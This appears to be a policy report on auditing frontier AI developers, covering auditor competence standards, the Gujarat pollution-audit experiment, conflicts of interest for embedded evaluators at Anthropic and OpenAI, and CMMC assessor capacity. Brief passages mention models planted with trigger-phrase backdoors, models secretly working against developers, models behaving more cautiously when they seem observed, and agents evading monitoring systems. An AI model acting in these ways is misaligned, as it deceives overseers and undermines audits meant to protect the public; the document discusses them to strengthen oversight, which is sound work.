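ISO/IEC 42006 supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, which Tolland must already meet. Many clauses in ISO/IEC 42006 simply apply the general rule, but it adds requirements where AI makes a difference, such as in staff knowledge, audit length and certificate wording. The requirements differ by job, and the members of an audit team can pool much of the technical knowledge they need (ISO, 2025).

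| Role at Tolland | Required knowledge |
|---|---|
| Person who reviews Northmere's application, picks the team and sets the length of the audit | ISO/IEC 42001, AI law, general AI concepts, terms and risks of the client's industry |
| Every auditor | AI, management systems, principles of auditing, ISO/IEC 42001, the life cycle of an AI system, the client's industry |
| Audit team as a whole | AI law, every control listed in ISO/IEC 42001, risk and impact assessment, data quality, bias, software development, machine learning methods |
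| Person who reviews the team's report | Nearly everything the auditors need to know |

The team must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. This requirement is closer to a test of competence than most items on the list, because it describes something auditors must do.

The person who picks the team needs to know only general AI concepts. If that person doesn't realise how much Northmere's safety depends on the way it tests its models, the team may include no one who understands such tests. The reviewer of the report could notice the gap, but only after the team has finished its visit. ISO allows a less technical person to make the final certification decision, provided that a different employee reviews the report.

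Each auditor needs education or training equivalent to university level and at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including one year related to AI. Auditors must complete 24 hours of training. Within the past five years, they must have spent at least ten days auditing management systems or taken part in three such audits. A more experienced auditor must have supervised them during at least one full certification or renewal audit and one of the shorter surveillance audits that follow.

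Team leaders must have taken an active part in every stage of at least three audits, under someone who has already carried out three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Few people in a new field have this experience, so ISO allows a transition period of up to two years after the year of publication. Until the end of 2027, three information security audits can count in place of three AI management audits. The person who leads Tolland's visit to Northmere may therefore never have worked on an AI management audit.

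A more lasting weakness is that ISO lists the subjects but lets each certifier decide how well its staff must know them. Tolland could require its auditors to be able to design a test of a language model, or only to explain what such a test is for. An accreditation body should object to a very low requirement, if its own assessors recognise it as one. The standard includes no common examination that would show how two certifiers differ.

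ISO has stricter rules on access. Before the audit, Tolland must ask whether Northmere will withhold any confidential material, such as source code or raw data, and decide whether it can audit adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit must wait until Northmere arranges access. An auditor must therefore know enough to recognise which missing documents would make an audit inadequate.

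Even if Tolland does all of this well, its certificate will not show that Northmere's model is safe, because ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation's procedures and Tolland need not test the model. The certificate must state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services, so Northmere cannot put a safety mark on the model. A product certifier could use the certificate as one piece of evidence, but would still have to examine the product. Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of tech policy, warned that people sometimes mistake ISO/IEC 42006 for a standard covering all AI audits.

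Some practitioners doubt that ISO/IEC 42001 reveals much even about the organisation. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could meet certain criteria with very little work or with an enormous amount, and that "I could build a Walmart between the two". Better-trained auditors could describe that gap in their reports, but they could not fail a company that does the minimum the standard requires.

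### How cybersecurity tests its assessors

Unlike ISO/IEC 42006, CMMC has a common examination for assessors. According to ISACA's *How to get CCA certified*, candidates must hold a junior certificate, complete a course and pass the examination. They also need three years of experience in cybersecurity and one in assessment or auditing. Once certified, they must report at least 120 hours of further training every three years. The Code of Federal Regulations' *CMMC Certified Assessor (CCA)* also requires a recognised qualification for the job. Lead assessors need five years of experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or auditing.

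A common examination prevents firms from setting a low standard for their own staff. It can also cover faults that a candidate might not meet in years of practice. But a candidate who chooses the right answer from a printed list may not find the same fault among several hundred servers.

Requiring a minimum number of years of experience keeps out complete beginners, but it measures only time spent. An assessor who misses half the faults gains experience as fast as one who misses none, and may gain it faster if clients prefer lenient assessors.

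The Code of Federal Regulations' *CMMC Certified Professional (CCP)* lets holders of the junior certificate take part in real assessments while a full assessor oversees them and makes every final determination. The supervisor can see whether the trainee asks good questions and follows up evasive answers. But nobody knows beforehand which faults the client has, so if they both overlook one, the trainee's record will show a successful assessment.

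A proficiency test solves this problem because the organisers know the answer. FedRAMP, the US programme that checks the security of cloud services for federal agencies, introduced a rule in 2018 requiring all its third-party assessors to take a hands-on exercise run by the Baltimore Cyber Range. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attack and defence. Assessors could take the exercise as a team, and during the pandemic A2LA (2021), the body that accredits them, let team members work over Zoom from up to five locations.

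A team exercise suits work that people do in teams, but a strong member can make up for a weak one, so the result may not reveal the weakness. FedRAMP proposed adding an individual exercise for penetration testers. An AI audit firm has the same problem if its reputation depends on one gifted tester who may not be assigned to the next client.

### A worked example

Suppose the organisers of a proficiency test build twenty copies of a developer's computer system. They plant a defect in ten of them, such as an account that can copy the model's weights without a second approval, and leave the other ten sound. Two auditors, Ames and Birk, examine all twenty without knowing how many are defective.

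| Result | Ames | Birk |
|---|---|---|
| Defective systems passed | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Sound systems failed | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| False-pass rate | 10% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 40% | 0% |
| Correct verdicts | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The false-pass rate is the share of defective systems that an auditor passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound systems that an auditor fails. Birk gives more correct verdicts than Ames, so an examination with a single mark would rank him first, but he passes four times as many defective systems. If one stolen copy of the weights could do great harm, Ames is the better choice, even though four of her ten clients with sound systems would face delays and unnecessary repairs.

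Neither rate is enough by itself, because an auditor could avoid every false pass by failing all twenty systems, or every false alarm by passing them all. The organisers should also ask for reasons, because an auditor can reach the right verdict by luck. Ames would do so if she failed a defective system because she disliked its password policy and never noticed the unapproved account.

Ten defects are too few for a precise measurement. An auditor who misses 30% of defects in the long run has about a 15% chance of missing at most one of the ten. With 50 defective systems, the same auditor's chance of missing at most five is below 0.1%. But a full examination of even one system can take weeks, so a practical test would have to use small exercises, each aimed at one skill. Like a witnessed audit, the test would also show auditors at their most careful.

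### Whether AI safety can have a known answer

Organisers could now test some AI auditing skills by planting faults for auditors to find. They could forge an approval in a set of copying records, or train a model to give dangerous help only when a request contains a certain phrase. Safety researchers already build "model organisms", which are models with deliberate faults, to study how such faults arise.

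The half of the test that uses sound models is more difficult, because organisers can know that they planted nothing in a language model, but not that it has no dangerous behaviour of its own. If Ames fails a model they believed to be sound, she may have raised a false alarm or found something they missed. They could ask her to reproduce the behaviour, which would settle many cases. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, or just different, so a good score would not guarantee success with an ordinary model.

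Other findings depend on judgement. An auditor might have to decide whether Northmere's tests are thorough enough to support its claim, or whether a safeguard would still work on next year's model. Organisers cannot plant the answers to such questions and would have to get them from experts, who may disagree.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how far experts agree on a related task, judging proposals for AI safety research. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

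Before the discussions, researchers from one pair agreed with those from the other on which of two proposals they preferred 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not help, since overall agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that researchers had revised after discussion and said they were strongly confident in. These made up 65 of the 353 comparisons.

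For their final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time. A more usual method gave 83%, but it covered only 50 of the pairs. The best AI model matched the chosen answers 60% of the time and the others did no better than chance, so examiners could not just have a model mark the exam papers.

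In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9% because one did not know of relevant earlier work. A competence test should catch both problems. But 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views on how much weight to give importance, novelty and practicality. More skill would not necessarily remove those disagreements, and an examiner who marked one side wrong might be testing whether candidates agree with the examiner.

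Auditors might agree more often than these researchers did. An auditor asks whether a system meets a stated requirement, which is usually a narrower question than which of two research ideas is better. Auditors also have more time. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's *TASTE* post calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. But the 77% applies to pairs selected because the difference looked clear, and real audits include unclear cases. The study had only ten researchers, some of whom judged work outside their speciality, so it cannot establish how often AI auditors would agree, but it is a good reason to measure that before writing an examination.

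An examiner could give each proposed question to several experts separately and keep only those with a clear answer. This test would be fair but would leave out many of the disputed questions, and a decision to release a model may depend on one of those. For disputed questions, examiners could mark the reasoning instead of the conclusion, so two candidates who reached opposite conclusions could both pass. Examiners could check whether a candidate found the relevant evidence, noticed what was missing and stated which assumption would change the verdict if it proved false.

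### Making AI auditing a profession

Professions usually have training, examinations, a code of conduct and a way to remove people who break it. BABL AI and ForHumanity already train and certify AI auditors. Nearly everyone Groves and colleagues interviewed saw some benefit in certification or accreditation, partly because it could keep out people who lack the skills and help good auditors show clients their quality.

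The interviewees were less sure that certificates would achieve this. One interviewee with a stake in certification said it is hard to tell certificates that "just look nice" from those that imply real ability. Another saw little reason for people with plenty of expertise to get one more certificate. If experienced auditors don't get certified, a certificate could come to suggest that its holder is new to the field. Many interviewees also thought their own organisation was the best one to run certification.

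Interviewees disagreed most about whether to set a standard before audit methods are good. Some thought that even an imperfect standard would get auditors working in the same direction. Others feared that a poor one would turn audits into a formality and discredit the profession. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, offers support for both views. It made such audits more routine, but the measure it prescribes only compares how different groups fare, not whether the tool chooses suitable people. A tool that picked applicants at random would score well. An auditor could therefore be fully competent in the prescribed method without being able to determine from it whether the tool works.

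Groves and colleagues recommend certifying people in separate modules, so that a certificate shows which kind of work its holder can do. A general certificate might lead an auditor to take on a medical system without the knowledge to recognise its dangers. Certifiers could also replace the module on testing chatbots without making everyone retake the module on evidence. The recommendation is based on only 15 interviews, several of them with people who might sell or need the certificates, but it fits the range of skills that Northmere's audit requires.

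Testing specialists in separate modules would not show whether they can work together. Groves and colleagues treat explaining one's findings to people from other disciplines as a separate skill, since a lawyer and a programmer may each understand only part of a requirement. To test that skill, examiners would have to give a whole team one system with a planted fault that no team member could find alone.

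## Who pays the auditor, and other conflicts of interest

An auditor skilled enough to find a fault in Northmere's controls may still have reasons to leave it out of the report. Rules for auditors usually aim to keep them free from both the client's control and bias, a combination most people call independence. As a practical test, an auditor has a conflict of interest if it would be worse off for giving its client a failing result, even if it has never let this influence its findings.

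### Five conflicts

The most common conflict arises when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that fails the developer Northmere may lose the job next year, and other developers may hear why. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would be the first outside evaluator to work inside the company. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying for the work directly, although it said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better and that neither existed yet. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so a harsh finding could upset a company that is both its client and an important supplier.

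An auditor may also have to judge its own advice. If Tolland's consultants design Northmere's rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights, Tolland's auditors will be reluctant to find the rule useless. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, has a milder conflict. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo had already worked with OpenAI to stress-test training methods meant to prevent such behaviour, and is now assessing whether OpenAI's training encourages it. The conflict is milder because Apollo tested those methods rather than designing them, but an assessor that has published work with a developer may still be slower to conclude that the developer has gone wrong.

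Owning shares in the client is a simpler problem, since a bad report could lower their value. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But an evaluator's owners can have a similar interest without holding shares if they hope the client will buy their firm, which would give them good reason to stay on friendly terms with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of the firms now assessing its models, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down.

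Individual auditors may hope for a job with the client, or have friends there. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if accountants' independence rules applied to it.

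The fifth conflict can affect even an auditor who takes no money from developers. METR is funded by donations and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but it cannot examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies provided their most capable internal models and approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions and on some unflattering claims.

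### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy for the first of these conflicts in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required plants likely to pollute heavily to hire private auditors. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

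On paper, the scheme had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Members of each audit team needed relevant degrees, and the regulator had to recertify the team every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

The plants still chose and paid their auditors, however, and the prices were suspiciously low. Plants under the ordinary rules paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). At those prices, many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements.

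The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, in the audit years 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to new rules.

| | Old rules (240 plants) | New rules (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
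| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Back-checks | None that auditors knew of | 20% of plant readings, unannounced |
| Extra pay for accuracy | No | In the second year |

Staff from engineering colleges carried out the back-checks. They arrived without warning, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. The colleges could not audit these plants, so they were not checking their competitors. Each audit had a 20% chance of a back-check, so an auditor who invented readings in ten audits had an 89% chance of being back-checked on at least one.

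In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how close their readings came to the back-checks. To put all the pollutants on a common scale, the researchers divided the difference between the two readings for each pollutant by the standard deviation of the back-check readings. They averaged the results separately for water and air, then averaged those two figures. A perfect match scored zero. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

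Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. In that group, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. Such false reports were 23 percentage points less common under the new rules, a fall of about 80%. Auditors under the old rules reported pollution on average 0.30 standard deviations below what the colleges measured. The new rules raised reported pollution by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, at least half of that gap.

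Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's work under the two systems and still found the improvement, so the new rules had changed how auditors behaved and not just attracted more honest ones. Certifying better firms would have left much of the problem in place, because the same firm could be fairly honest at one plant and dishonest at another.

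A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, with most of the reduction at the plants that polluted most. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants risked the most from a truthful report. The reform didn't lead more plants to submit audits, though. In each of the two years, about 30% of plants under the new rules failed to submit one, for reasons that included closing down and disputing that the scheme applied to them.

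### What the experiment leaves open

Every plant under the new rules got random assignment of auditors, the central pool, the higher fee and the back-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement over the old system. Accuracy pay began a year later. The researchers compared the two years and found signs that it improved reporting further, but that comparison was not randomised, and auditors might have improved in the second year anyway.

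Duflo and colleagues argue that the scheme's parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could accept the higher fee and take a side payment from the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work, despite some risk of exposure. An assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the laboratory costs would still be tempted to make up the readings. This reasoning is persuasive, but nobody has tested a version of the scheme with one part missing.

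The higher fee alone probably doesn't explain the result. The researchers estimated that taking proper measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them, while the new fee was 21,000 rupees above the old average. On these figures, an auditor who switched to honest work earned slightly less from each audit.

Northmere's auditors would face much the same temptation as Gujarat's. The Gujarat experiment is the best available evidence that changing who chooses, pays and checks auditors can make them more truthful, but several differences between the two settings make it hard to say how large the effect would be for AI.

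A pollution reading has an agreed method and a legal limit. Some AI findings come close to this, because a second tester could send Northmere's model the same 2,000 requests, or examine the same copying records, and compare results. But whether Northmere's safety tests are thorough enough is a matter of judgement, and paying auditors to match the back-checker on such matters would reward them for guessing the back-checker's opinion. Accuracy pay should therefore cover only findings that someone can reproduce.

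Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, while the White House accord covers six companies and very few organisations can audit them. If only three firms were qualified to audit Northmere and one was lenient, random assignment would still give Northmere the lenient firm a third of the time. The Gujarat regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, whereas the accord is voluntary.

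The money in Gujarat's pool came from research funders, so the experiment cannot show whether companies would pay into a pool without demanding a say in how to spend the money.

The plants knew when their auditors were coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day. AI models may do something similar. Krywko reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. An auditor who tests Northmere's model through an employee's account might therefore see better behaviour than the public does, so a back-check should use an ordinary customer's account.

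### Rules in cybersecurity and finance

CMMC's main conflict rule bars a firm from assessing a defence contractor that it has helped prepare for the assessment. The contractor still chooses which authorised firm will assess it and pays that firm. In FedRAMP, cloud companies also hire and pay the assessors whose reports federal agencies rely on. Both programmes have detailed requirements for assessors but keep the payment arrangement that Duflo and colleagues replaced.

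A ban on auditors advising their clients is fairly easy to enforce, because consulting produces contracts and invoices. It is less effective against favours between separate firms. A consultant can recommend an assessor who rarely fails anyone, and the assessor can send unprepared contractors to the consultant. Gujarat did not separate advising from auditing. Its auditors had to recommend ways to reduce pollution and might return the next year to inspect the results.

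US financial regulation has also restricted the advice auditors sell more readily than the way they are paid. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 limited the other services that auditors may sell to companies they audit. Three former heads of the US securities regulator spoke in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the proposal failed. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

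There is evidence that the size of the client's business matters. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two credit rating agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. This comparison was not an experiment, but its results are consistent with those from Gujarat.

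### A proposal for AI auditors

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed deep access for checking developers' claims, and they accept that private auditors will do most of this work. They would make auditors disclose their financial relationships and would standardise the terms of engagement, so that a developer such as Northmere could not shop around for a firm with convenient terms. People moving between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction, would have to wait through a cooling-off period. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

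Disclosure is the weakest of these measures. The hospital group would learn that Tolland earns a third of its income from Northmere, but would still have to decide how far to discount Tolland's findings. Standard terms would help more. They could let auditors choose their own tests and change the scope when something unexpected turns up, as Brundage and colleagues want, and let the company correct factual errors but not change the conclusions.

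The proposal also defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | State of practice in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
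| AAL-3 | A fuller picture of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Auditors need more access at higher levels. They may need to examine the inner workings of models, how the company trains them and how it divides its computing power, read records of management decisions, and interview staff. Some material is so sensitive that only part of the audit team might see it, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

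Unless the law compels access, a more ambitious audit makes the auditor more dependent on the company's goodwill. For an AAL-1 audit, Tolland might need only a special account for testing the model. For an AAL-2 audit, it would also need access to Northmere's internal records and staff, and Northmere could withdraw all of this access after an unwelcome report.

Strict conflict rules also reduce the supply of auditors. Much of the knowledge an auditor needs about training advanced models exists only inside the companies that train them. If former Northmere employees have to wait two years before auditing AI companies, some of what they know will be out of date. If they are barred permanently, Tolland may have to send people who have never seen a large training run. Brundage and colleagues want both strict independence and rapid growth in the number of auditors, but the two aims conflict. People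 from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the proposal, and all three organisations now assess models inside OpenAI.

One compromise is to apply the strictest rules client by client. A former Northmere engineer could audit other developers but not Northmere, although those developers might worry about their trade secrets. Another compromise is to let the engineer explain Northmere's systems to the audit team while people without ties to the company write the conclusions. Consortia and subcontracting, which Brundage and colleagues suggest as ways to fill gaps in expertise, would make this arrangement easier.

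Evaluators have also begun to write rules for their own working conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators' work. Transluce plans to use it to document the terms of its work at OpenAI. This would show readers which limits the company imposed but would not remove them. AEF-1 would have more effect if evaluators agreed to turn down work that fell short of it, but that would be hard for a small organisation when a leading developer finally offers it access.

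### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun doing this with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the team equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions.

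OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI. METR plans to look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful results. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception in a six-week pilot starting in early December.

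Goodfire, by contrast, studies what happens inside models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to auditing, and Goodfire would be a poor choice to certify the same models later.

Payment is less of a problem for AI auditors than it was in Gujarat. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither the organisation nor its staff will accept money from OpenAI, which will provide only computing power, equipment and a place to work. METR depends on donations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Accenture is the clear exception, because Anthropic pays it. AI companies influence auditors mainly through what they let them access and publish.

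| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and records of past runs |
| Company's power over publication | Can require some redactions, but has no veto | Can request redaction of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redaction of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |

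Limits on scope can protect a company less visibly than redactions. If Transluce never sees a test, it cannot report that the test is poor, and there is nothing to redact. Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which makes refusing somewhat embarrassing. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce staff member involved, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

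The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious limit. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the worst behaviour appears in an unreleased model that OpenAI's staff already use, outsiders may not hear of it from Transluce.

OpenAI also controls how Apollo can use what OpenAI's employees say. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the system's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company a say over testimony from employees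 who may know about problems that left no written record.

Critics think the OpenAI arrangement falls well short of the September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

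Auditors need enough contact with staff to learn what the documents leave out, but that contact can also lead to friendships. Maurice Chiodo, the mathematician who says auditors mainly need access to people, also warned Krywko that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the set-up "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

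METR's published work is some evidence against complete capture. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and another organisation also found new vulnerabilities in a similar exercise at OpenAI. In November 2026, METR published a review of the risks from Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research. According to NPR, the review caused concern in the field and led to calls for new regulation. An evaluator that cared only about pleasing Anthropic would be unlikely to have published it. But outsiders cannot see what METR softened or left out, and METR says it has sometimes held back.

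Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. The evaluators are in a weaker position, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, while Anthropic, as Gyges points out, could revoke any authority METR has over it.

### Which remedies would help

A central fund would directly address the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own auditor. If the six signatories of the accord each contributed a hypothetical $2 million a year, the fund could pay Tolland a fixed fee for auditing Northmere, whatever Tolland concluded. Six companies could run such a fund without much difficulty. They could create it by contract without waiting for a law, so its absence is partly their own choice.

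If the six companies ran the fund together, no single company could punish a strict auditor, but all six might prefer auditors who caused little trouble. An independent board or a government agency would be a safer manager. Donations, which METR relies on, also free an evaluator from relying on its clients for money, but donors can lose interest or have investments in AI.

If an outsider assigned auditors, developers could not shop for a lenient one. This works best when auditors are paid from a pooled fund, since a company that pays its auditor directly can still haggle or pay late, even if it did not choose the auditor. Because so few organisations are qualified, the outsider would first have to identify those with the right skills for each system, then choose among them at random. Developers would need some right to object, because a badly secured audit firm could expose their models'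 weights to thieves. The fund's managers could require reasons for each objection and publish how often each company objects.

Rotation is weaker by itself. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, presumably because an auditor that had to leave one plant still needed the next one to hire it. In AI, rotation could also replace a team that had finally learned Northmere's systems with one that would have to start over. Rotation makes more sense for embedded evaluators, where friendship is a larger part of the problem. For example, METR could replace two of its six people at Anthropic every six months and keep most of the team's knowledge.

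CMMC's bans on consulting are worth copying, but AI evaluators would need a clear line between a finding and advice. If METR discovers that an AI agent can evade Anthropic's monitoring, it should tell the company how, but if METR then designs the new monitoring system, someone else should test it. The ban could be expensive for small organisations that pay for their evaluations by selling other services, which is another reason for a funding pool that covers the full cost of an audit.

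None of these remedies gives an auditor the right to enter the building or to publish. Until a law does, contracts would have to. A contract could, for instance, fix the length of an evaluator's stay, so that Northmere could not end it the week after an unwelcome report. It could also send disputes over redactions to someone Northmere does not employ. Transluce can take such disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, which is more independent than OpenAI's executives but is still part of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

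## Whether there are enough auditors

Strict rules on skill and independence reduce the number of people allowed to audit, while each new law or pledge that requires audits gives them more work. A programme with too few auditors has to make companies wait, shorten the audits or let some companies go unaudited.

### A formula for capacity

Assessment capacity is the number of audits that a programme's auditors can finish in a year at a stated quality:

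capacity = assessors × working weeks per year ÷ assessor-weeks per audit

An assessor-week is one person's work for a week, so a team of three that spends four weeks on a company uses 12. A programme with 600 assessors who each work 46 weeks a year could finish 600 × 46 ÷ 12 = 2,300 audits of that size a year. If each audit took three assessor-weeks, the same assessors could finish 9,200, but each company would get a quarter of the assessor time.

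CMMC, the US defence department's scheme, shows how large the demand for auditors can be. About 80,000 contractors need a Level 2 certificate, the level for those holding sensitive but unclassified information, according to Smith (2026) in *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*. The certificate lasts three years, so assessors would have to complete about 26,700 audits a year.

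| Assessor-weeks per audit | Audits a year by 600 assessors | Share of demand | Assessors needed to meet demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2,300 | 9% | About 7,000 |
| 3 | 9,200 | About a third | About 1,700 |

The formula assumes that every assessor audits full time. But some also teach or consult, and others rarely use their certificates, so true capacity is lower by an unknown amount.

### Too few assessors for CMMC

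The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned about CMMC's capacity in March. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) counted 92 authorised assessment firms in December 2025 and 633 certified assessors, close to the 600 in the example. Of those assessors, 290 were qualified to lead an assessment. Team leaders were probably not the bottleneck, since each team of three assessors needs only one.

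The defence department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials told GAO that they had not assessed such risks because the department could not control private firms' capacity, and that senior officials could waive the assessment requirement if necessary. GAO replied that waivers would not solve the underlying problem and that frequent waivers could defeat the programme's purpose. The department had also ruled out waivers for work restricted to contractors with security clearances, so those contractors' suppliers would need certificates however long they had to wait.

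Capacity can also fall when the rules change. CMMC still uses a 2020 version of its security standard, although NIST issued a newer one in 2024. If the department adopts it, updating the training and examinations could take up to a year.

GAO did not estimate how many assessments the 633 people could carry out. The department agreed to GAO's recommendation to plan for outside risks, but four months later, on July 13, it suspended the phase that would have made third-party assessments compulsory from November. In an accompanying memo, the department also told contracting officers to remove the requirement from solicitations and existing contracts, according to *The Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, a summary by the law firm Cohen Seglias.

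The Department of War's official announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), gave cost and bureaucracy as the reasons. *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Lopez, 2026) reported that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also said there were too few assessors to do all the evaluations by November. More than 100,000 companies needed assessments and only around 100 assessors could perform them, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*.

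The figure of 100 appears to count firms instead of people. A month later, The Cyber AB's *Response to the DoW's "Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden (RFI)"* (2026) reported over 110 assessment firms and over 1,100 certified assessors. The same confusion had appeared in May, when *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cited experts who wanted thousands of third-party assessors instead of about 100. Thousands of people would be consistent with the table above, but thousands of firms, at the current average of ten assessors each, would be far more than the programme needs.

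There was still a shortage of assessors. For 1,100 people to complete 26,700 assessments a year, each assessment could take no more than 1.9 assessor-weeks, or about three days for a team of three. But the department had always planned a rollout lasting until late 2028, rather than certifying everyone by November. Contractors would have needed certificates as they competed for contracts that required them.

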